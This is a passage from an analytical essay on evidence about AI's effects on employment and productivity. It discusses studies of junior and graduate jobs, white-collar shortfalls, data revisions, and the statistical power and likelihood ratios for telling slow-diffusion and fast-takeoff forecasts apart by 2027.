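The result is also hard to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's American résumé data, in which junior employment fell by about 9% at firms that adopted AI. A 9% fall in an 8% share would be about 0.7 percentage points, twice the largest fall the Danish study could have missed. The two studies may describe different kinds of firms, because the American adopters advertised for AI specialists, which is a bigger step than encouraging staff to use a chatbot, as the Danish employers did.

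Comparing adopters with non-adopters can't reveal an effect that is the same for both. If all employers cut hiring of beginners equally because they expect AI to do the work soon, the estimated effect is zero. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for wider effects and found that the 11 occupations kept a steady 20% share of all Danish hours and earnings. In their survey, 99.5% of non-users said that AI had not affected their earnings. But the survey covers only people already working in these occupations, so it leaves out graduates who weren't hired. The researchers mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as one possible reason for the decline.

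The Danish registers also end two years after ChatGPT's release, before companies had AI agents that could do long tasks without supervision. In late 2024, 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and some had new tasks such as checking AI output or detecting AI-written homework. Humlum and Vestergaard think firms are reorganising work before employment and pay change, as the productivity J-curve predicts, but their null results are equally compatible with the reorganisation never having much effect.

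### Unemployment among exposed workers and new graduates

The economists Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag asked in August 2025 whether unemployment was rising faster among workers more exposed to AI. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?* updates their calculation to 2026. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth, so the job market seems to be weakening for everyone.

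If each fifth contains about 34 million people, 500,000 more unemployed workers in one fifth would raise its unemployment rate by about 1.5 points, which should be visible. An increase of 50,000 would raise it by only 0.15 points and could easily go unnoticed. Graduates looking for their first job are missing because they have no previous occupation from which to calculate their exposure.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied this missing group directly. They used the CPS to follow people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education, and focused on June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates is nearly two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year because a new class is looking for work. Fairlie and Wu also thought 2026 might be the first year in which workplaces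 used AI widely enough for its effects on graduates to show.

They compared the summer of 2026 with previous summers, and recent graduates with both older graduates and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise in unemployment in any of these comparisons. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not started looking raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points but did not change the result. Across occupations, they found some evidence that unemployment was related to the availability of remote work, which fits Lambert and Schindler's explanation better than one based on AI.

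A rough calculation indicates how large a rise the CPS could miss. Suppose it reaches 1,000 of these graduates in the labour force each month. Because it interviews most households several months in a row, three summer months would include only about 1,500 different people. If 7% of them are unemployed, the margin of error for one summer is

1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 1,500) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

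Comparing that summer with the average of four earlier ones raises the margin to about 1.4 points, and comparing graduates with another group raises it further. The survey would therefore probably detect a 3-point rise but could easily miss a 1-point rise. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in graduate employment but weak evidence against a moderate decline.

Fairlie and Wu's result also depends on which earlier summers they used for comparison. Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, according to New York Fed figures that SIEPR cites. If AI contributed to that gradual rise, part of its effect was already present in those earlier summers.

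*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment among graduates from the most exposed degree subjects has fallen by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they have moved into lower-paying sectors. This is consistent with Fairlie and Wu. If a fifth of graduates were in this group and all those without jobs counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate for all graduates would rise by only about 1 point. The fall in earnings would not affect the unemployment rate.

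### Executives' answers and companies' AI spending

Executives mostly report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, Ivan Yotzov and co-authors surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found widespread use of generative AI but limited perceived effects on employment or revenue per worker. SIEPR reports that 80% of executives in a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey had seen neither a change in headcount nor an improvement in productivity from their AI investments.

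In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, and equal numbers reported gains and losses. Total employment could still change if the firms differ in how many jobs they add or cut. If 20 small firms each hire one person because of AI and 20 large ones each cut 50 jobs, the net loss is 980 jobs.

These surveys probably detect dismissals better than they detect hiring that never happened. An executive will remember a department the company closed, but may not know how many jobs its managers decided not to advertise. Human resources executives, who are closer to recruitment, say AI's effects are more evident in merged roles and avoided hiring, according to SIEPR.

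Ramp, which provides expense management software, can see what its clients spend on AI. Its researchers Ara Kharazian, Lisa Simon and Ryan Stevens found that employment at firms that bought AI grew by 10% in the two years after adoption. The firms with the highest AI spending per employee drove the increase. Spending records measure adoption better than job adverts do, because they include firms that use AI without hiring specialists.

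The 10% is nevertheless weak evidence that AI creates jobs, because Ramp's clients are disproportionately technology firms and growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI. The study does make it unlikely that heavy AI spending typically leads to large, immediate staff cuts at firms like Ramp's clients. The more representative sample of Danish workplaces showed neither growth nor decline in employment.

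### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published a more worrying report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 path. The researchers say the gap comes from weak hiring rather than layoffs. They also caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

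The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumed growth path. Suppose white-collar jobs grew from an illustrative 30 million at the end of 2019 to 31.9 million almost seven years later.

| Assumed growth a year | Jobs expected in autumn 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 31.9 million | None |
| 1.2% | 32.5 million | 0.6 million |
| 1.6% | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
| 2.0% | 34.3 million | 2.4 million |

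Raising the assumed growth rate by 0.4 points adds about 900,000 jobs to the estimated shortfall, with no change in actual employment. A real example is Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026), which reported a shortfall of 2.3 million jobs in a group of office industries, based on hiring patterns from 2010 to 2019. The industries may not match those in the Burning Glass report, but starting in 2010 would also tend to give a steeper trend, because it leaves out the 2008 recession and includes the whole recovery.

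Job growth during a recovery is a poor guide to later growth. Between 2010 and 2019, US unemployment fell from nearly 10% to below 4%, so employers could add jobs much faster than the population grew. They couldn't do that again starting from 4%. *Missing Workers and Missing Jobs Since the Pandemic* criticises an earlier count of 5 million missing American jobs for this reason. The 2005–2019 path is less affected because it includes the recession, but using it still means assuming that growth would have continued at its old pace without AI.

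The report's other main figure does not depend on a trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. With total employment of about 160 million, employment in the rest of the economy has grown by about 3.6%. If white-collar employment had grown at the same rate, it would be about 1.9 million higher than it is. But this result also depends on the choice of comparison group, because much of the recent growth elsewhere has been in health care, where an ageing population creates jobs whatever happens to office work.

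The white-collar decline is real, but its timing doesn't clearly point to AI. It began in the spring of 2023, when few businesses used generative AI for much of their work. Job adverts provide more specific evidence of an AI effect. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it was almost unchanged. That average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, which may make the recent figures look worse.

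The Burning Glass figures are consistent with the Yale tracker. White-collar jobs fell by 700,000 while other jobs grew, which reduced the white-collar share of US employment from about 20.9% to 19.9% over three and a half years. That shift would add only about one point to an index of the occupational mix. It can be a serious loss for people seeking office work and still look like ordinary change in the Yale data.

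### How beginners can lose out while totals stay stable

A loss of jobs for beginners need not reduce an occupation's total employment, or even its average pay. Suppose 100,000 people work as accountants, and 8% of them are aged 22 to 25. Firms then employ a fifth fewer young accountants but slightly more older ones. Young accountants earn $50,000 a year and older ones $80,000, and nobody gets a raise.

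| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants aged 22–25 | 8,000 | 6,400 |
| Older accountants | 92,000 | 93,600 |
| All accountants | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Average pay | $77,600 | $78,080 |

A 1.7% rise in employment among older accountants is enough to offset a 20% fall among the young. Accountants' share of all jobs then stays the same, so the Yale index doesn't move. Average pay rises by 0.6%, because fewer accountants earn beginners' salaries. Unemployment among experienced accountants need not rise if firms simply hire fewer graduates.

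A milder version of this happened in Denmark, where the early-career share of jobs in the 11 exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points from around 8%, while those occupations kept their 20% share of the country's hours. The pattern is similar in the American payroll data. SIEPR notes that employment among software developers and customer service representatives has fallen for young workers but held steady or grown for older ones.

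Such a loss can't stay hidden in stable totals indefinitely, because the missing beginners would eventually have become experienced workers. If accounting firms kept employing a fifth fewer young people and never hired the missing ones later, after four years the shortfall would cover ages 26–29 as well as 22–25. With 8,000 accountants originally in each group, 3,200 would be missing instead of 1,600. Firms could fill the gap with older recruits for a while, but the supply of experienced accountants would shrink too. A lasting decline in entry-level hiring should therefore begin to appear among workers in their late twenties. The ADP data already show a 5-point gap for ages 26 to 30, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

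## Whether data published before 2028 can separate the two views

Official statistics published by the end of 2027 will cover only part of that year. Most of the figures will be provisional, and productivity growth varies so much from quarter to quarter that only a large change would stand out.

### What will be out by the end of 2027

Productivity data published before 2028 will run only through the third quarter of 2027. The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally publishes third-quarter figures in early November, revises them in December, and publishes fourth-quarter figures the following February, according to its *Schedule of Releases and Revisions for Productivity Program*.

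| Source | Latest period covered on 31 December 2027 | When it should cover all of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly productivity | Third quarter of 2027 | February 2028 |
| Annual total factor productivity (TFP) | 2026 | During 2028 |
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| American Community Survey (ACS) | 2026, if it is on time | September 2028 or later |
| ADP payroll records | About October 2027 | Early 2028 |

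The payroll dates assume a delay of about two months, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues published data for June 2026 in August.

The ACS results may be late. The Census Bureau usually publishes each year's results the following September, as the Federal Depository Library Program's *Understanding American Community Survey Data* (2026) explains. But in August 2026 the Census Bureau (2026) was still planning the release of the 2025 results. A letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, quotes the Bureau as saying it had no release date yet because it was assessing a new Commerce Department order on protecting respondents' confidentiality. If the problem lasts, the 2026 results could be late too.

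Economists who study young people in particular occupations also need the survey's individual responses, which come out after the main results. The Census Bureau first planned to release the 2024 responses on 16 October 2025, according to ProximityOne's *2024 American Community Survey*, but the bureau's *2024 Data Release Schedule* (2025) gives the actual release date as 4 December. A similar delay in 2027 would leave researchers less than four weeks before the end of the year to analyse the data, which would describe 2026.

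The government shutdown of autumn 2025 was more disruptive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released productivity figures for the third quarter of 2025 on 8 January 2026, nine weeks after the planned date of 6 November. A similar shutdown in autumn 2027 would push that year's third-quarter figures into 2028.

The shutdown also left a permanent gap in the jobs data. The Bureau published no employment report for October 2025, although it released employers' figures for that month with November's, according to TradingView's *Schedule for US economic data delayed by government shutdown*. Nobody carried out the October household interviews for the CPS, so studies such as Massenkoff and McCrory's lose two of the month-to-month comparisons they rely on, September to October and October to November.

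### How much the first figures change

The Bureau has changed its estimate for every recent quarter, often by about a percentage point.

| Quarter | Successive estimates of annualised productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9%, 5.2%, 4.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8%, 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8%, 0.3%, 1.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4%, 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6%, 4.9% |

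The last of these revisions took just over a month. Nearly all of it came from output, because new data had raised estimated GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that economists had already seen the GDP figure and expected productivity growth to be revised to 4.5%.

Errors like these partly cancel out over several quarters. Benchmark revisions, in which statisticians correct survey-based figures using fuller records, are a bigger problem for long averages because they can move many quarters in the same direction. If the monthly employer survey overstates jobs, it also overstates hours, so true output per hour is higher than the published figure.

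In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimate of hours worked in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Estimated productivity growth since late 2019 rose from 2.0% to 2.2% a year, mostly because of this revision. The same release added a new quarter with 2.8% growth, but one such quarter would raise a six-year average of 2.0% by only about 0.03 percentage points.

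The revision added roughly 1% to estimated output per hour over six years, nearly as much as the 1.3% gain from AI by early 2025 that Bick and colleagues estimated from their survey. A routine revision to hours can therefore change measured productivity about as much as AI may have in its first two years.

The next benchmark revision is due in February 2027, according to Newsquawk. Each revision corrects employment for March of the previous year, so the February 2028 revision will cover figures only up to March 2027. Figures for most of the hours worked in 2027 won't be benchmarked until February 2029.

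Revisions can also remove an apparent boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics originally estimated that productivity at nonfinancial corporations grew by 4.3% in 2024. It cut the estimate to 2.6% in January 2026 and to 2.4% by November. An economist who regarded growth above 4% as the sign of an AI boom would have seen one at these companies in the original estimate but not in the revised ones.

### How large an acceleration would have to be

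Statistical power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For productivity growth, it depends mainly on how much the quarterly figures vary and how many quarters of data there are.

The figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity up 0.3 percent in first quarter 2026* (2026) have a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from the first quarter of 2021 to the first quarter of 2026. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. For eight quarters, it is

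2.7 ÷ √8 ≈ 0.95 points

Average growth over two years would have to differ from its normal rate by 1.96 × 0.95, or about 1.9 percentage points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level. If the normal rate is 2.2%, the average since 1947, growth would have to average at least 4.1%.

The last eight quarters published before 2028 will run from the fourth quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2027. Productivity grew by 2.4% over the first four of them, so it would have to grow by about 5.8% over the next four to bring the average up to 4.1%.

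Using twenty quarters makes the test more sensitive because the standard error falls to 2.7 ÷ √20, or 0.60 points, and a difference of 1.2 points would be detectable. The twenty quarters ending in the third quarter of 2027 begin with the one in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and growth has averaged roughly 2.7% over the first sixteen. That is well short of the 3.4% needed to show an acceleration from the long-run rate of 2.2%. The threshold is only 2.7% if the baseline is the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, and growth would just reach it by continuing at the same rate for another year. Whether the same figures count as a significant acceleration or as nothing unusual therefore depends on which past period is considered normal, and neither result would identify the cause.

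The table shows the test's power for three accelerations. Half a point a year is the most AI seems to have contributed so far, and 1.5 points is the boost Goldman Sachs economists expected once adoption is widespread.

| True acceleration | Chance of detecting it in 8 quarters | Chance of detecting it in 20 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8% | 13% |
| 1.5 points | 35% | 70% |
| 3 points | 88% | Over 99% |

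To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point acceleration, economists would need about 229 quarters, or 57 years.

These calculations make the two views look easier to separate than they are, because they assume that quarters are independent of one another, that future growth will vary as much as it has since 2021, and that everyone knows the normal rate exactly. If quarters were independent, calendar-year averages would have a standard deviation of about 1.35 points. The averages for 2021 to 2025 range from −1.3% to 3.5% and have a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so strong and weak quarters seem to come in runs. Five years are too few to be sure, and they include the recovery from the pandemic.

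The period since 2021 may also have been unusually calm. Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* puts the standard deviation at nearly 4 points between 1947 and the mid-2000s. With that much variation, the threshold would be 2.8 points for eight quarters and 1.8 points for twenty. Separately, if economists had to estimate the normal rate from the previous eight quarters, the eight-quarter threshold would rise from 1.9 to about 2.6 points.

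Explosive growth would be easy to detect within two or three quarters, because the 18% annual growth in Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario is nearly six standard deviations above normal. But a single quarter can mislead. In the second quarter of 2020, output per hour rose at an annualised rate of 20.9% because the pandemic cut hours faster than output, particularly in low-paid services such as restaurants.

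### How long economists took to recognise the 1990s boom

Economists can be slow to recognise a change in productivity growth, as they were with computers. Kahn and Rich report that US productivity grew by about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995 and by about 3% a year from 1996. It took years for most forecasters to accept that the growth rate had doubled.

*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collected the long-run forecasts that official bodies and private economists published early each year.

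| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 2.7% |
| White House Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The professional forecasters became more pessimistic in the first two years of the boom. The White House economists had raised their forecast by only 0.1 points by early 1999, then added 0.7 points in one year. Data revisions contributed to the delay, because economists at the time did not have today's figures.

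Even after the forecasts rose, economists disagreed about what was happening. Nordhaus (2002) recounts Robert Gordon's argument that there was no rebound outside the computer industry once he had allowed for the business cycle and changes in measurement. Economists now have much the same argument about data centres and the information sector. Kahn and Rich think most people waited until the faster growth had survived the 2001 recession before accepting that it would last.

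Economists were just as slow to recognize when growth fell. The slowdown began in 1973, but in 1978 the White House economists still forecast 2.1% growth, and they cut this to 1.5% only in 1979. Kahn and Rich note a widespread belief that policymakers overestimated the economy's potential in the meantime and kept interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule describes how forecasters changed their minds:

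new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

Suppose the old estimate is 1.5% and growth jumps permanently to 3%. After one year the estimate is 1.67%, and after five years it is about 2.2%, less than halfway to the new rate. Slow adjustment is reasonable because most large changes in annual growth turn out to be temporary, so forecasters who responded fully to each good year would usually have been wrong.

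Better methods can shorten the delay. Kahn and Rich's model also uses consumption and workers' pay, which should rise along with productivity in the long run. Using only the data available at the time, it would have detected the 1990s acceleration within about two years. Their more technical paper, *Tracking the new economy*, finds that productivity data alone don't provide enough evidence of such a change. Share prices didn't help, because they are too volatile. This is a reason to treat the stock market gains in scenarios such as *AI 2027* as weak evidence of an acceleration.

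The method may work less well for AI. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay adjusted for inflation rose much more slowly than productivity. If AI raises output without raising pay, the model could classify a lasting acceleration as temporary. Pay data also caused an error in 2005, when an apparent slowdown in pay led the model to signal that the boom might be ending. Revised data later removed the slowdown.

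Even if the model worked as well as it did for the 1990s, an acceleration that began in early 2027 would not be clear until about early 2029.

### What different results in 2027 would mean

A likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is under two views. Multiplying the odds before the observation by the ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × (probability under one view ÷ probability under the other)

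If both views make an observation equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the observation is no reason to favor either view, even if it fits one of them well.

Neither side has published forecasts detailed enough for this calculation, so the probabilities in the next table are illustrative. They cover the year to the third quarter of 2027. A sharp fall is a drop in white-collar employment of at least 5%, or about 1.6 million jobs, whatever happens to productivity. The table splits the fast-takeoff view into two versions because the date matters so much. The numbers in brackets are likelihood ratios relative to slow diffusion.

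| Outcome | Slow diffusion | Takeoff after 2028 | Takeoff in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth of 4% or less | 88% | 86% (0.98) | 40% (0.45) |
| Productivity growth above 4% | 10% | 11% (1.1) | 40% (4) |
| Sharp fall in white-collar employment | 2% | 3% (1.5) | 20% (10) |

The 10% probability of growth above 4% under slow diffusion comes from the power calculation. If the underlying growth rate is 2.3%, ordinary variation would push a four-quarter average above 4% about one time in ten. Even if a takeoff happens in 2027, there is a 40% probability of ordinary growth, because AI companies might keep their best models for their own research.

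If someone considers slow diffusion and a takeoff after 2028 equally likely, an ordinary year would reduce their probability for the takeoff from 50% to just over 49%. This result doesn't depend much on the numbers chosen. Even if an ordinary year were certain under slow diffusion and only 80% likely under the later takeoff, the probability would fall only to 44%. The probability of a takeoff in 2027 would fall further, from 50% to 31%.

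Ordinary growth in 2027 would be weak evidence against a fast takeoff because both groups expect it. In their joint essay in Asterisk, they predicted that the world in early 2029 would look much as it did in 2025. The J-curve weakens the evidence further, since businesses reorganising around AI may produce less for a while.

One year of productivity growth above 4% would not refute slow diffusion. Such a year is four times as likely if a fast takeoff is already under way as it is under slow diffusion, so it would raise the probability of a current takeoff from 50% to 80%. But most writers who predict a fast takeoff now expect it to start later, and in that case such a year is only 1.1 times as likely as under slow diffusion. A pause in hiring or a data revision could also produce one year of growth that high.

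A sustained surge would be much stronger evidence. If growth exceeded 4% for three years in a row, and the years were independent, the ratio would be 4 × 4 × 4, or 64. This would raise the probability of the takeoff from 50% to more than 98%. The true ratio would be lower because the years would not be independent, since an investment boom can also last three years. It would still be high if TFP also accelerated and the growth reached businesses that use AI, not only those that sell it.

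That evidence can't exist by the end of 2027 unless growth jumps sharply, because growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 was only 2.4%. Ordinary variation would almost never produce growth of 10% in one year. If the probability of such growth is 0.2% under slow diffusion, which allows for something as strange as the pandemic, and 5% under a takeoff in 2027, then a single year of it would be 25 times as likely under a takeoff.

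A productivity surge would be stronger evidence against the slow-diffusion view than for the fast-takeoff view, because both views could be wrong. Companies might adopt existing kinds of AI very quickly without AI ever automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor would then be wrong about the speed of adoption, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors could still be wrong about what happens inside AI companies.

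The sharp fall in white-collar jobs has the highest ratio in the table, but its interpretation would depend on whether there was a recession. Munoz and Sly (2026), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found that employment in the occupations now most exposed to AI has historically risen and fallen more over the business cycle than employment in other occupations. A recession would therefore cause some of the losses that people expect from AI.

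The table's 2% and 20% could break down as follows if a recession has a probability of one in ten.

| | Slow diffusion | Takeoff in 2027 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a sharp fall in a recession | 15% | 30% | 2 |
| Probability of a sharp fall without one | 0.5% | 19% | 38 |

Job losses would be much stronger evidence in a growing economy than in a shrinking one, which may matter in 2027. Mutikani reports that the US economy lost jobs in November 2026, which economists dismissed as a blip, and that markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in December and perhaps again in January. Higher rates would also revive the argument that rates, not AI, are keeping young people out of office jobs.

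### Whether the fast-takeoff view can fail

A critic could object that this reasoning makes the fast-takeoff view impossible to refute, because ordinary growth doesn't count against it and its authors can always move the date. The complaint about dates has some basis, since during 2025 they moved their median dates for strong AGI later by two to four years.

But evidence can still count against the view, because it predicts when strong AGI will arrive. Suppose Kokotajlo gave strong AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2029, which would fit his group agreeing "only barely" that it probably won't. Suppose proponents of slow diffusion gave it 1%. If 2029 began without strong AGI, the likelihood ratio of his view to theirs would be 0.60 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.6. If 2030, his median date, also ended without it, the ratio would be about 0.5, because he would have given that outcome a 50% chance. Larsen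 and Lifland have later medians, so their versions would take longer to lose as much support. In each case the evidence would be the absence of strong AGI, and GDP figures would add little.

A forecast should still be judged by its original dates after its authors revise them. *AI 2027* describes companies almost ceasing to hire programmers in July 2027 and AI doing a quarter of 2024's remote jobs by the end of that year. If neither happens, the April 2025 forecast was wrong about the timing, even though its authors had already changed their minds. A forecaster who kept moving the dates back by a year every year would deserve less and less trust, whatever the latest date was.

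The claim that AI will speed up its own research can also be tested before the economy changes, using measurements like METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the speed-up stayed near twofold for several years while models kept getting better at coding, the feedback that the fast-takeoff authors expect would be missing. If it rose to fourfold and then eightfold, slow-diffusion authors would have to explain why this didn't lead to strong AGI. The joint essay's authors said in Asterisk that they were working together on metrics to tell the two futures apart.

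Normal growth in 2027 would also be weak evidence for the slow-diffusion view, because proponents of a fast takeoff predicted it too. But the slow-diffusion view is easier to refute with economic statistics, because it rules out a large AI-driven surge in the near future, while the fast-takeoff view rules out very little before 2029.

### Whether payroll records can settle it sooner

Payroll records have two advantages over productivity figures. They are available within about two months, and they cover enough people to follow small groups. If 7.4% of the 3.5 to 5 million workers in the ADP sample are aged 22 to 25, the sample includes at least 260,000 people that age, far more than any monthly household survey reaches. Official jobs figures for workers of all ages come out even sooner, usually within days of the end of the month.

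Both views predict what the payroll records have shown so far, so those records cannot yet separate them. The kept-pace shortfall for young workers in exposed occupations grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, or by almost 0.4 points a month. At that rate, it would reach about 25% by October 2027, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no such forecast and do not claim that the trend will continue. An author who expects a fast takeoff could easily accept a 25% shortfall, and so could one who expects slow diffusion, because programming and customer service are among the first jobs that AI should affect.

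If a wider gap had a probability of 80% under the slow-diffusion view and 85% under the fast-takeoff view, the likelihood ratio would be less than 1.1. Even though the data are very precise, a wider gap would be weak evidence because it is likely under both views.

A change in how fast the shortfall grows would be more informative. If it grew twice as fast from June 2026, the shortfall would reach about 31% by October 2027, and payroll records would show the difference within months. Researchers would have to rule out a recession and the other explanations that already complicate the 19% figure. They would also have to check that the method had stayed the same, since changes in how they matched job titles to occupations cut one of their earlier estimates by more than half.

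The clearest payroll evidence against slow diffusion would come from experienced workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. If it fell by 5% in a year while the economy grew and companies in the same industries produced more, employers would be replacing people who already knew their jobs, in many occupations at once. Narayanan and Kapoor expect replacement on that scale to take decades.

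Even this would not show that AI had automated AI research. ADP removes firms' identities, so researchers can't use its records to see whether AI companies still need their human scientists. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain automates most of its research before it releases the models that replace other companies' staff. If a takeoff followed this pattern, it would be well under way before payroll records showed anything unusual.
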